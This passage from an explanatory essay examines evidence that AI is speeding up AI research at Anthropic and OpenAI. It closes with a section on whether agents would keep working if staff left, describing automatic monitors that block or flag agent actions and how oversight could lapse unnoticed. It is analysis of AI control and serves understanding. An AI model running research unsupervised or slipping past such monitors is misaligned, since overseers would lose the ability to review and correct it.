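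All these estimates rely largely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR says its figure could be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve fastest on those. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. METR adds that further automation could soon make the figure too low.

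Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The remaining evidence is still stronger than a company's word about itself, because METR accepts no payment for its work and was willing to criticize Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

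In informal polls in October, the staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, a much higher figure than METR's. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Research can also double in pace without continuing to accelerate by itself. A company that hired twice as many good researchers might work much faster for years, but it would not speed up further unless it hired more. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In the returns model described earlier, this means AI was adding to the research effort, but not enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

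METR's findings make that judgement less comfortable to rely on, but they don't overturn it, because they concern the current pace of progress and not whether it would keep speeding up with no other help. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, and it saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in the second finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

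Forecasts for the next stage are close together. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In late September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others wrote in a paper that some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing research projects of several months by about the middle of 2028. Such projects would be much longer than the few days in OpenAI's definition of an intern. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to make this happen, which gives them unusual knowledge but also an interest in the answer.

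### If the people left

Nobody has tested whether an AI company's research would continue without its staff, but the evidence allows a reasonable guess. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If the staff stopped working but left the computers on, most of the agents would presumably continue their current tasks.

Agents that often need help with single tasks would be unlikely to finish a long project alone. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, each of which would take a person four to eight hours. If agents need help with half of such tasks, and needing help on one doesn't depend on the others, the chance of completing all ten alone is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This estimate is rough. Some of the interventions at OpenAI may have reflected people's preferences rather than the agents' need for help,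 which would make the chance higher, but the figures also leave out tasks that failed even with help, which would make it lower.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly through people working with AI assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, likewise write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

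Some of the dependence on people is a choice. A company could let an agent approve a training run by changing a setting, though the decision might be a bad one. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale, pause or release a system, which is a rule it made and could drop under pressure from competitors. Changing a setting would not fix a lack of research judgement, however.

Oversight could also disappear without slowing the agents down. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor examines every action on the platform before it happens. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. If those people left, the research would go on as before, but nobody would look at those cases. Research can therefore depend on people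 to keep it under control even if it doesn't need them to make progress.

The physical supplies would last longest without new human decisions and would be the hardest to replace. Chips already installed can keep calculating for years if technicians replace failed parts and somebody pays for the electricity. AlphaEvolve can improve a circuit design, but it can't manufacture the chip or connect a data centre to the grid. An AI that could do all the software research might keep improving itself on the machines it already had, but it would still depend on people for power and repairs.
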